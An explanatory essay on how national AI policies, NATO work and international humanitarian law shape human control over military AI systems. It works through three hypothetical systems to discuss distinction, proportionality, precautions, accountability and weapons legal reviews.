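# How national AI policies, NATO policy and international humanitarian law shape human involvement in military systems

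## Human involvement and the rules that govern it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons, in software that picks out possible targets, and in work far from any fighting, such as maintenance and supply. Human involvement means any part people play in such a system, from designing and approving it to using it and reviewing what it did. Engineers decide only part of this involvement. Before design begins, governments have signed treaties, legislatures have passed statutes and defence ministries have issued directives, and commanders add their own orders before anyone uses the system. Much of the treaty law is international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) have agreed further policies among themselves.

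Three hypothetical systems, all belonging to the same NATO member, illustrate the differences. System A is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its operator marks out an area of 5 km by 5 km. The munition searches it for up to 30 minutes and, without further approval, strikes what it classifies as a tank. System B is software that proposes 120 targets per 12-hour shift to one officer, who approves or rejects them. System C predicts the maintenance needs of transport aircraft.

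Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator after someone has switched it on. System A meets this definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, so, arguably, did the Israeli Harpy drone, which could already find and destroy radar emitters in the early 1990s, and the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly pick and attack targets without a radio link. System B is a decision-support system, in which the software ranks and recommends and a person formally decides.

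### Why states want people involved

Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, follow earlier studies in grouping the reasons for human involvement as legal, ethical and operational. IHL places duties on states and people, so someone must be able to carry them out. Many governments also hold that a person should weigh a decision to kill and be able to answer for it, whatever the law allows. Commanders also want systems that work, and a brigade cannot use System A if it hits the brigade's own tanks.

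These reasons can justify different levels of human involvement. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles works best if nobody pauses to approve each shot, and the legal and ethical concerns are usually smaller because its targets are missiles. System C raises almost no question under IHL, but a missed crack in a wing can kill a crew, so the air force still wants a mechanic who can overrule the software. Decision-makers therefore need to specify what human involvement is for before they can determine how much a system needs.

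It also matters when people act. Before use, they choose the training data, test the system and set its limits. During use, they may watch it, correct it or stop it. Afterwards, they work out what happened, and retrain the software or discipline a colleague. Nearly all the human involvement that matters for System A happens before launch, while for System B it happens during the officer's shift. System C can rely on checks after use, because mechanics can compare each prediction with the part they took off the aircraft.

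### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role in terms of a control loop. A person in the loop must approve each engagement. A person on the loop watches the system and can step in while it runs, which researchers also call supervisory control. When people are out of the loop, nobody can step in once the system has started. According to Just Security, "in the loop" roughly matches the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and "on the loop" comes closest to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Horowitz points out that no American rule requires a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite one.

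The image of a loop fails in the conditions that matter most. Boardman and McNeish list these: an enemy or bad weather cuts communications, the response has to come too quickly for a person, there are more systems than people can supervise, or there is more information than a person can take in. If System A had a radio link and an abort button, its operator would be on the loop until the enemy jammed the link, and then out of it, although nobody on the operator's side had decided this. Speed has the same effect on a ship's defences, because a missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first shows on radar 6 km away arrives in 20 seconds.

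The same hardware can also have an operator in the loop or on the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 its chief executive said that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts that person in the loop. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final targets on their screens, but each drone had software that let it continue after losing its signal. Just Security reports both cases, which suggest that a loop label describes the settings and orders in force at the time at least as much as the machine.

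Where nobody can act in real time, people can only act beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) explores "advance control directives", by which a person authorises a system's actions ahead of time, in something like a contract, for situations that will unfold very slowly or too fast for anyone to follow. Boardman and McNeish accept that such prior control may be the only feasible kind, provided that people allow in advance for the moral, ethical and legal contingencies. Before launching System A, the commander must ask what it will do if a column of refugees enters the box in the twenty-fifth minute. If it will still strike a tank beside them, the commander can shrink the box, shorten the search or keep the munition on the ground. However, an instruction written the day before cannot cover something nobody foresaw, whereas a person who is watching can respond to it.

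### What human control consists of

A definition that covers both kinds of control cannot depend on whether a human is in the loop. HFM-330, a research task group under the Human Factors and Medicine Panel of NATO's Science and Technology Organization, wrote such a definition for its own use. Its final report came out in January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. In the group's working description, people have human control when they can make informed choices soon enough to influence an AI-based system, to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, immediately or in the future. This does not require a single controller or anyone watching when the weapon strikes. Van Diggelen, who chairs several NATO groups on the subject, describes control as the work of several people, some acting in advance and some in real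 time.

The description rests on six dimensions from an earlier NATO exploratory team. Each is a matter of degree.

1. Freedom of choice: how far the user can choose among all the courses of action that are open. If System B's screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the officer cannot ask for another hour of surveillance, which may be the right decision.
2. Ability to change the system's behaviour, either live or through limits set in advance. The operator of System A has this through the box and the 30-minute limit.
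3. Time to take in the information, decide and act. System B's 120 proposals in 12 hours leave the officer six minutes for each, with no breaks and no other duties.
4. Understanding of the situation. Whoever launches System A needs to know whether civilians or friendly armour have moved into the box since the last reconnaissance flight.
5. Understanding of the system: its current state, where its information came from, how good that information is and why it recommends what it does. One of System B's proposals may rest on this morning's drone video and the next on a week-old report, and the officer should be able to tell which is which.
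6. Ability to predict how the system will behave and how its surroundings will affect it. Engineers who know that System C learned from aircraft at mild, wet bases can expect it to misjudge wear in desert dust.

How much time is "sufficient", or how accurate a picture, depends on the system and the mission, and even the group's sample system requirements leave each project to fill in the figures. The dimensions still help show where human involvement is weakest. Having plenty of one seems to do little to make up for a lack of another. An officer who had an hour for each target but no idea where the proposals came from would gain little from the extra 54 minutes.

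### Four terms for the human role

Governments and campaigners have not agreed on one term for the human involvement they want. The most common is "meaningful human control", which means enough human control to meet legal and ethical duties. The campaign group Article 36 popularized the phrase, but it still has no agreed definition. Boardman and McNeish cite the legal scholar Kwik, who argues, as several states do, that such an ambiguous term is a poor tool for making policy or law. They also distinguish it from "effective human control", which concerns military performance, because a crew can have enough control to win a fight but not enough to fight lawfully.

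The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control." U.S. Department of Defense policy requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This phrase has no formal definition either. Just Security reports that American diplomats at the United Nations described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. A commander can exercise judgment in launching a weapon without being able to control it afterward. For example, a commander who has good evidence that a stretch of desert holds an enemy tank battalion and nobody else exercises a good deal of judgment in sending System A there, but cannot call it back. Someone who thinks meaningful human control includes the power to stop a weapon would object to that launch, while the American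 wording could permit it.

Britain's Ministry of Defence declared in 2022 that it opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Involvement" is broader than "control", and "lifecycle" means that the work of designers and testers can count. A state could therefore point to a thorough test programme while leaving nobody in a position to influence a strike. The ministry partly guards against this by treating the ability to exercise human judgement over a system's outcomes as essential, though it allows the level of control to vary.

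Human control is only nominal when a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame for a breakdown, and lacks the time, understanding or power to change the outcome. The researcher Elish calls a person who takes the blame this way a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Of the three invented systems, B carries the greatest risk of nominal control. An officer approves every one of its targets but, with six minutes and a bare list, may affect the result less than a commander who draws System A's box with care.

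### The layer above design and use

That officer's ability to do the job depends largely on choices other people made earlier. The top layer of the HFM-330 lifecycle covers organisational culture, the operational environment, law, policy and doctrine (a force's official guidance on how it fights), and it influences every later stage. Politicians, policy-makers and military leaders make the decisions in this layer. Boardman and McNeish explain that, for a NATO country, it includes national AI policies, the national defence AI policies that follow from them, NATO policy and, for some types of system, IHL. The later stages are design and development; testing and evaluation, verification and validation; training, rehearsal and mission planning; the mission; and the debrief. The order is not strict, because a change of policy or a new theatre of war can send a system already in service back for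 redesign and new tests, sometimes in the field.

If the national policy of System A's owner required that an operator be able to call off any strike, the designers would have to add a radio link that resists jamming and decide what the munition does if the link fails. Testers would have to try jamming the link, instructors would drill operators in aborting strikes, and planners would keep the search box within radio range. At the debrief, someone would ask whether an operator had tried to abort and whether it had worked. Without the policy requirement, perhaps none of this work would be done.

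Culture belongs in the same layer because no written rule determines whether a superior thanks an officer who rejects half of System B's proposals or replaces that officer with a faster one.

Another framework, by Verdiesen and colleagues, sets three perspectives on control (governance, socio-technical and engineering) against three periods (before, during and after deployment), which gives nine boxes. Boardman and McNeish, who think it perhaps the most comprehensive framework in the research literature, fill the boxes with examples. For governance, IHL, national AI policy and legal review come before deployment, rules of engagement and legal advice to commanders during it, and an evaluation of whether the policy worked after it. The socio-technical examples include training, monitoring of compliance and analysis of critical incidents. The engineering examples run from checks on training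 data, through limits on the system's behaviour for a particular mission, to retraining on data from that mission.

The framework is useful for identifying empty boxes. For example, a force might have tested System B thoroughly and trained its officers well but assigned nobody to review the targets they approved. A filled box is much less informative, because a training course counts as an entry whether it lasts a month or an afternoon.

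### Who makes the rules

The rules governing human involvement differ in origin, reach and permanence. Rules of engagement, in the last row below, are orders on when and how military units may use force in a particular operation.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | The states that join it | The parties agree an amendment or a new protocol, usually over years |
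| Statute | A national legislature | Everyone the act covers, which can include all government agencies | The legislature passes another act |
| National policy | The head of government or the cabinet | The departments and agencies it covers | The government issues a new decision |
| Defence directive | The defence ministry | The ministry and the armed forces | The ministry reissues, amends or cancels it |
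| NATO policy | The allies, by consensus | NATO's own staffs and commands; the allies commit themselves politically and act through national rules | The allies agree a new text |
| Doctrine | Military staffs, national or NATO | It guides commanders, who may depart from it with good reason | The staffs publish a new edition |
| Rules of engagement | Political authorities and senior commanders | The forces in one operation | The same authorities send new orders, within hours if need be |

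A rule lower in the table can narrow what the law permits but cannot widen it. Rules of engagement may forbid System A in a province where IHL would allow it, but no commander's order can make an unlawful strike lawful. The rules that are quickest to change can therefore tighten the requirements for human involvement overnight, or relax them the next day within the limits of law and policy.

In the United States, the standard of human judgment is set out in a defence directive, number 3000.09, which is easier to change than a statute. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel such directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense, and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. The president can order changes sooner. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. Five days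 later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The rules also differ in whom they cover. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones. If an intelligence service owned System A, a defence directive might not cover it, while a treaty would bind the state whichever agency used the system. NATO policy applies across borders but depends on the allies interpreting it the same way. One of NATO's stated goals is for its members to develop a shared understanding of what autonomous systems are, so presumably they do not have one yet.

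Some rules apply only to a particular class of system, so whether they cover a system depends on how it is classified. Directive 3000.09 deals with autonomy in weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fall under it. System B's position is similar. Because it fires nothing and a person formally makes every decision, a directive of this kind could cover System A but not System B, even though one shift of System B can lead to 120 strikes and System A carries a single warhead.

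## What international humanitarian law requires in an attack

IHL's rules on attacks apply in the same way regardless of how a government classifies a system. They bind the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, whether they launch a munition that finds its own target or approve a target proposed by software. Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. System A carries out such acts, and System B's officer approves them. System C does neither, so these rules do not apply to it.

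### Which states the rules bind

Additional Protocol I covers international armed conflicts, which are mostly wars between states, and the United States has not joined it. Customary international law covers much of what the treaty does not. It consists of rules that states follow in the belief that the law obliges them to, and it binds even states that have not joined the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect the victims of war, has published a study of these rules. In the study's chapter on Rule 14, *Proportionality in Attack*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012) find that state practice has made proportionality a customary rule in both civil and international wars. The duty to take precautions is also a customary rule in both. These rules also bind armed groups that are not states, according to the ICRC (2020).

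| Duty | Article of Additional Protocol I | Customary rule | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only combatants and military objectives | 48, 51(2), 52 | 1, 7 | Is this person or object a lawful target now? |
| Launch no indiscriminate attack | 51(4), 51(5)(a) | 11–13 | Can we aim this weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects? |
| Launch no disproportionate attack | 51(5)(b) | 14 | Would the civilian harm we expect be excessive? |
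| Verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 | What else could we check? |
| Choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 | Would another weapon, place or hour hurt fewer civilians? |
| Cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful | 57(2)(b) | 19 | What has changed since we decided? |
| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it | 57(2)(c) | 20 | Could a warning get people out of the way? |
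| Among targets of similar value, pick the least dangerous to civilians | 57(3) | 21 | Is there another way to gain the same advantage? |

Some of the protocol's rules have not become customary law. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2023 study by Bruun, Bo and Goussac for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the Article 36 duty to review new weapons as an example.

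States can also agree that a rule is customary law but disagree about what it contains. Under Articles 50 and 52, an attacker in doubt must presume that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. The U.S. Department of Defense denied in its 2015 Law of War Manual that customary law includes any such presumption. Leading experts called this a "clear error", according to a commentary in the *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series (2023), published by the Lieber Institute at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point. The department reversed its position in July 2023. Another commentary in the same series re-examines whether the presumption is customary law and whether the change was prudent.

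### Distinction

The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank normally meets this test by its nature. A hotel can meet it through its use while troops are sleeping there, but usually no longer does once they leave. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and nobody may attack soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have left them defenceless.

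The test applies to a particular object at a particular moment, but whoever launches System A does not know which tank the munition will find, where or when. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that users must therefore assess in advance every possible strike, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active, and allow for changes they can reasonably foresee. On this reading, each engagement is a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but if nobody can recall the munition, the launch is the last moment at which anyone can apply the law. By then the commander must be satisfied that anything the munition might classify as a tank will be a lawful target, from the first minute to the thirtieth.

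That judgment is manageable only if the type of target is narrow. A tank generally remains a military objective, though not if it is a burnt-out wreck or its crew are climbing out to surrender. A lorry that soldiers have borrowed is a target only while they are using it, and to a sensor it may look the same as a lorry full of people fleeing. The ICRC wants a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Bruun and colleagues drew on a November 2022 workshop in Stockholm, where most of the 27 legal experts agreed that such targets cause fewer problems but did not agree that the law already forbids the others.

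People are harder to identify as lawful targets than vehicles are. A soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it can produce similar sensor readings, and a fighter's status can change within seconds. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people. According to Bruun and colleagues, some states and experts reply that this reasoning depends on the limits of current recognition technology, which may come to match or surpass human ability. Better recognition would weaken the argument about misreading a surrender, but it would help less with a civilian who steals weapons from a base, whose status depends on whether they intend to sell the weapons or give them to the enemy.

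Article 51 forbids attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, but the meaning of "specific" is also disputed. Some of the Stockholm experts thought that a class of objects, such as the tanks in a given area, was specific enough. Others pointed to the ban on treating several separate objectives in a town as a single one, and inferred that a weapon programmed to attack several distinct targets in one mission might be unlawful. The American position is closer to the more permissive view, since it allows a commander to use an autonomous function to engage specific targets that the commander did not know of at activation. On that position, System A is lawful in principle. This seems reasonable for five tanks in open desert, but harder to defend if the same tanks are scattered through a market town.

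System B's officer is in principle better placed, because each proposal gives a target and a place to which the officer can directly apply the Article 52 test. But a list of 120 will probably include buildings and vehicles that are military only through their use, and evidence of use can quickly become outdated. If the software proposed a farmhouse because soldiers slept there last Tuesday, the officer needs to know whether they are there today. An officer who cannot find out, and still has real doubt, should reject the proposal, so a high rejection rate may only mean that the officer is applying the law.

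### Proportionality

Article 51 prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The people planning or deciding on the attack estimate both the harm and the advantage beforehand, using the information reasonably available to them. An investigator should therefore ask what the commander had reason to expect, and treat the number of people who died only as evidence of that. The ICRC describes the ban as absolute. A commander has to do what is feasible to estimate the harm, but cannot defend a disproportionate attack by arguing that no less harmful one was feasible.

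Military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit, and both can change while System A is in the air. Destroying a tank that is leading an assault is worth more than destroying the same model while it waits for a new engine. The expected civilian harm depends on where the tank is, which could be an empty field or beside a bus queue. Indirect harm also counts if the attacker could reasonably foresee it, such as a town losing its water because the tank was parked against the pumping station. Since users cannot know which tank the munition will hit, the ICRC concludes that every possible strike must pass the proportionality test. In practice, the commander has to plan for the worst reasonably foreseeable combination, perhaps the tank of least military value in the most crowded place.

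Several states, including the United States and Britain, hold that attackers may weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this within limits. If a force sends loitering munitions against the radars of one air-defence system, it can count some of the wider operation's military advantage when justifying each strike. If it sends five munitions against unrelated tanks, it would need to justify each strike separately.

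For System B, the officer needs to know who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve. A score of 94% for "enemy command post" measures neither. Judging what the attack would achieve may not be the officer's job if only the brigade commander knows what tomorrow's operation needs. In that case, the commander has to pass that information down or make the decision.

### Precautions before and during the attack

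Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Feasible means practicable in the circumstances at the time, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account.

With System A, verification means checking the box, because nobody can check the target. The commander might send a reconnaissance drone over it just before launch, or ask the civil authorities which roads people are using to get out. The Stockholm experts listed six things that users of an autonomous weapon should know:

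- which categories of people or objects it could strike
- what will influence whether and when it strikes
- how its surroundings could affect it
- how and when the user can intervene
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of malfunction and mistaken identity.

Several of them also thought it unrealistic to expect a commander to understand the programming in depth. That seems right for System A, but its commander needs to know the classifier's error rate and whether the testers measured it in terrain like this.

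Six minutes may be enough time for System B's officer to assess a rocket launcher that has just fired, but far too little to assess a block of flats. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the law of war does not prevent decisions "at the speed of relevance" if commanders assess the available information in good faith. The department's manual also requires decisions to be consistent with the duty to take feasible precautions, as another commentary in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series explains.

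What is feasible also changes with technology. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* commentary on automation discusses this point. If System B can bring up this morning's drone video in ten seconds, watching it is feasible, and an officer who skips it has a weaker excuse than an officer in 1977 who skipped photographs that would have taken a day to arrive.

The six minutes are also partly a choice, and a headquarters that sets the pace itself can hardly cite it as the reason nobody checked. Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement that several people can share the duty to take precautions, and the United States has explained that the commander with authority over the necessary resources may be the one who decides whether a precaution is feasible. A colonel who can cut the list to 40 targets, for example, could give the officer 18 minutes for each.

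Planners must also choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. For System A, this covers the size of the box, how long it searches, when it is launched and whether to use it at all. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot by itself excuse failing to take a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If the brigade also has a munition with a video link and an abort button, and that munition would do the job, the law may require the brigade to use it instead. The argument is much weaker if the enemy is jamming every link, because the operator may then be unable to see the video or abort the attack.

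The duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch. It arises when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Article 57 assigns verification and the choice of means to those who plan or decide on the attack, but does not specify who must cancel it, so the duty plausibly applies to anyone who can stop the strike, including the operator. Once System A is in the air, its operator cannot act on new information about the target or the expected harm. One could argue that a duty nobody can perform does not arise, but the ICRC holds that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own. It says designers must let users monitor and deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or neutralise itself. This design requirement goes further than the wording of Article 57, and a state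 could reject it, but the state would still have to justify its commanders' choice of a weapon they could not recall.

Cancelling a System B strike depends on communications, because hours may pass between the officer's approval and the strike. If a school bus stops outside the target in the meantime, whoever sees it must be able to reach the person about to fire.

### How many matches would be civilian

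A commander can estimate what System A is likely to hit. Suppose that the box holds 5 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles, and that the classifier detects 90% of tanks and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If it examines every vehicle once, it will on average match 4.5 tanks (0.9 × 5) and 0.8 civilian vehicles (0.02 × 40). Civilian vehicles therefore make up 0.8 of 5.3 expected matches, or about 15%. The 2% error rate, though accurate, is misleading because the box holds eight times as many civilian vehicles as tanks.

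| What the box holds | Expected tank matches | Expected civilian matches | Civilian share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tanks, 40 civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 0.8 | about 15% |
| 5 tanks, 200 civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 4.0 | about 47% |
| 1 tank, 40 civilian vehicles | 0.9 | 0.8 | about 47% |
| 5 tanks, 4 civilian vehicles | 4.5 | 0.08 | about 2% |

The classifier is the same in every row. If four of the five tanks drive away after the last reconnaissance flight, the share of false matches rises as much as if civilian traffic had grown fivefold. If all five leave, every match is false. System A has a single warhead and strikes the first match it finds. If it encounters 5 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles in random order, it has about a 13% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle.

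Limits on area, time and target type are legal precautions because they change these numbers, and because System A's users have few other ways to carry out their duties. If vehicles are spread evenly, halving the area halves both kinds of match, so the civilian share of matches stays at 15%. To lower it, the commander has to redraw the box so that it keeps the tanks and leaves out the road, as in the last row of the table. Longer searches raise the share because more traffic enters the box. If two new civilian vehicles enter every minute, a 30-minute search adds 60 to the original 40 and raises the expected share to about 31%, while a five-minute search adds 10 and raises it to about 18%. Target type matters because a classifier set to find "military lorries" would probably mistake far more than 2% of civilian vehicles for targets.

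The attack in the first row may be unlawful. In a closely parallel example, the ICRC says that activating a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack when users could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Even if a 13% chance is a risk rather than an expectation, the attack could still be unlawful if redrawing the box would have cut that risk to almost nothing, because Article 57 requires feasible precautions even against unlikely harm.

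### Why the law sets no percentage

As Bruun and colleagues note, IHL sets no accuracy threshold or maximum failure rate. It is difficult to see where the law could set one. A cap on the classifier's error rate would not cap the harm, because every row in the table is consistent with a 2% error rate. A cap on the civilian share would not account for who is in the vehicles, what the tanks are about to do or whether a safer weapon was available. A 2% share could be unlawful if the commander could have reduced it to zero by waiting ten minutes. The figures also hold only in conditions like those of the test. Fog, mud on some vehicles or enemy decoys can make them useless.

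Because the law sets no number, two honest commanders can look at the same 15% and reach different decisions. Some states and experts have proposed that users be "reasonably certain" or have "sufficient assurance" of a weapon's effects, while others would ask whether the commander assessed the available information in good faith. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol is stricter, at least on identifying targets, because it requires a commander with even slight doubt to seek more information. A force can set its own ceiling, for example by forbidding any launch with an expected civilian share above 1%. Such a ceiling is useful as long as nobody treats a launch below it as automatically lawful.

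### Who answers for an error

Suppose System A destroys a milk lorry and kills the driver. Whether anyone has broken the law depends largely on what people did before the launch. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended incident does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the malfunction or mistake and the attacking party took due care. States and experts have not settled how much care is due.

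The death was probably an accident if a fresh reconnaissance flight had shown an empty road and the lorry then came out of a barn, but not if the commander knew that 200 civilian vehicles were in the box. Anyone who knew the error rate from the tests could have predicted about four false matches, though not that this lorry would be one of them, so it is hard to call the error unforeseen.

Breaking IHL is not always a crime. Under Article 85 of the protocol, attacking civilians is a grave breach, and so a war crime, when someone does it wilfully and causes death or serious injury. For an indiscriminate attack to be a grave breach, the person must also know that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Many lawyers read "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary carelessness. A commander who drew the box badly in haste may therefore have violated IHL without committing a war crime, although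 the force can discipline the commander under its own rules.

Operators are responsible for what they do, given what they know. An operator who sees schoolchildren in the box and launches anyway cannot blame the classifier. Under Article 86, superiors are also responsible for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it. This rule fits System B well, since a colonel who reads in the log that an officer approved 120 targets in 40 minutes has such information. It fits System A less well, because a munition is not a subordinate and cannot commit a breach. Its commander is directly responsible as the person who decided on the attack. Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, who can consult them on these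 judgments.

A state's responsibility is separate from the criminal responsibility of individuals. Under Article 91, a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it, even if no guilty individual has been identified. If ten people each made a small mistake in testing, planning and launching System A, the state can be responsible for the result even if no court could convict any of them.

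### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons will cause deaths for which nobody can fairly take the blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described such a "responsibility gap" in machines that learn, and in 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. The argument is roughly that we can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee or control, and a sufficiently autonomous weapon may do something that neither its programmers nor its commander could foresee or control. Punishing the machine makes no sense, so nobody is responsible. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

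The usual legal reply is that a person always decides to launch. The ICRC, which is critical of these weapons, agrees, and compares using a weapon whose effects the user cannot understand or predict to firing blind. If the commander could not foresee what System A would do, launching it was the violation. This reply closes much of the responsibility gap by placing blame on the decision to launch, but not all of it, because a commander who sincerely trusted a misleading test report may not have been reckless or even careless.

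Others reply that war has always caused deaths for which no one is to blame. An artillery shell with a faulty fuse can land on a house, and few people conclude that artillery is wrong. The comparison works for rare faults, but less well for a weapon that its users expect to make mistakes at a known rate. Bruun and colleagues report a concern that states will describe such mistakes as "unintended incidents" to deflect responsibility.

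State responsibility is the most complete legal answer to the accountability gap, since it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. People who worry about the gap tend to find it unsatisfying, because paying compensation from a treasury places no blame on anyone and may do little to deter the next careless commander. A bereaved family may also have no practical way to make a foreign state pay.

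How serious this gap is therefore depends on the purpose of holding someone responsible. If the purpose is compensation, the law already establishes who owes it, and the obstacle is enforcement. If the purpose is criminal punishment, the gap exists even for ordinary weapons, and autonomy widens it mainly by spreading decisions among more people who each know less. System B carries the opposite risk, that its officer will become a "moral crumple zone" and take the blame for mistakes that the person who set the pace or bought the software influenced far more.

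## Deciding which systems need a legal review, and carrying one out

A state has to check whether it may lawfully use a weapon at all long before a commander applies the rules on attacks. Lawyers call this check a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires every state that has joined the treaty to carry one out when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty also applies in peacetime, and reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds the state, including IHL, human rights law and environmental law.

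In another way the duty is narrower than IHL, which governs almost everything a force does in an armed conflict. If an army uses software to decide which wounded prisoners see a surgeon first, IHL applies to how the army treats them, but Article 36 does not require a review of the software because it is neither a weapon nor a way of fighting.

### How many states conduct reviews

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019). Buchan (2026) still relies on that count in *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review*. Other states may conduct reviews without announcing it, but most parties would be neglecting the duty even if the true figure were twice as high.

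The United States and Israel are the only states known to conduct legal reviews of weapons without having joined Additional Protocol I. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36, the protocol's review requirement, is customary law. Israel praises reviews but does not call them a legal duty. Sweden and the United States had set up formal review procedures by 1974, three years before the protocol existed, according to the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006).

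The ICRC argues that the duty also follows from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it. Buchan partly agrees. On Buchan's reading, a state would have to check a weapon against IHL before sending it to the battlefield, but would not have to start the check while engineers were still studying the idea, when changing the design is cheapest.

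### Sorting the hard cases

The treaty does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so states and scholars have supplied their own definitions. Most treat a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, together with any component integral to it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that the review of a missile system should include any targeting sensor installed as part of it. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

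Buchan adopts the military lawyer Justin McClelland's definition of a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. A method is a way of using weapons or means. Buchan limits this to general practices, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks, and excludes the tactics of particular units. Lawand reads the duty to review more broadly and includes tactics, operating procedures and rules of engagement.

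| System | How the definitions apply | Legal review? |
|---|---|---|
| System A | A weapon | Yes |
| Close-in gun on a ship | A weapon system, including its radar and software | Yes, because "attacks" include violence in defence |
| Software that assigns targets to many drones | Part of the weapon system if the drones act on its assignments; attacking in swarms is also a method | Yes, together with the drones |
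| Cyber tool | A weapon if its normal use causes physical harm; some states also count deleting data or disabling a network | Depends on the tool and the state |
| Surveillance drone | A means if its pictures help to choose targets, but probably not if it only maps terrain | Yes in the first case, if the state reviews means |
| System B | Disputed | Disputed |
| System C | None of the three | No |

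The drone software shows why reviewers need to look at how components work together. Each drone may have passed its own review on the assumption that a person would choose its target. Once software chooses the targets for 50 drones, that assumption is false, even though the drones themselves have not changed. Boardman and McNeish therefore call for a reassessment whenever developers integrate separate systems into a larger one.

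System C falls outside the duty because predicting when a transport aircraft needs a new pump has too remote an effect on attacks.

### The dispute over decision-support systems

Buchan would require a review of System B. His examples are two systems Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Gospel proposed buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender proposed people. Analysts checked the proposals and intelligence officers made the final decisions. Buchan still classes both systems as means of warfare because they helped people identify enemy forces and structures, and so directly affected Israel's offensive capability. The legal scholar Klonowska reasons differently but reaches a similar conclusion, that such software is at least a method of warfare.

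American definitions support the opposite view. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 Army regulation limits weapon systems to components that directly injure people or damage property. A list of farmhouses proposed as targets does not directly do either. Staffs have always worked from maps, photographs and informers' reports without submitting them for weapons review. The officer who approves a target must apply the law regardless of who or what proposed it.

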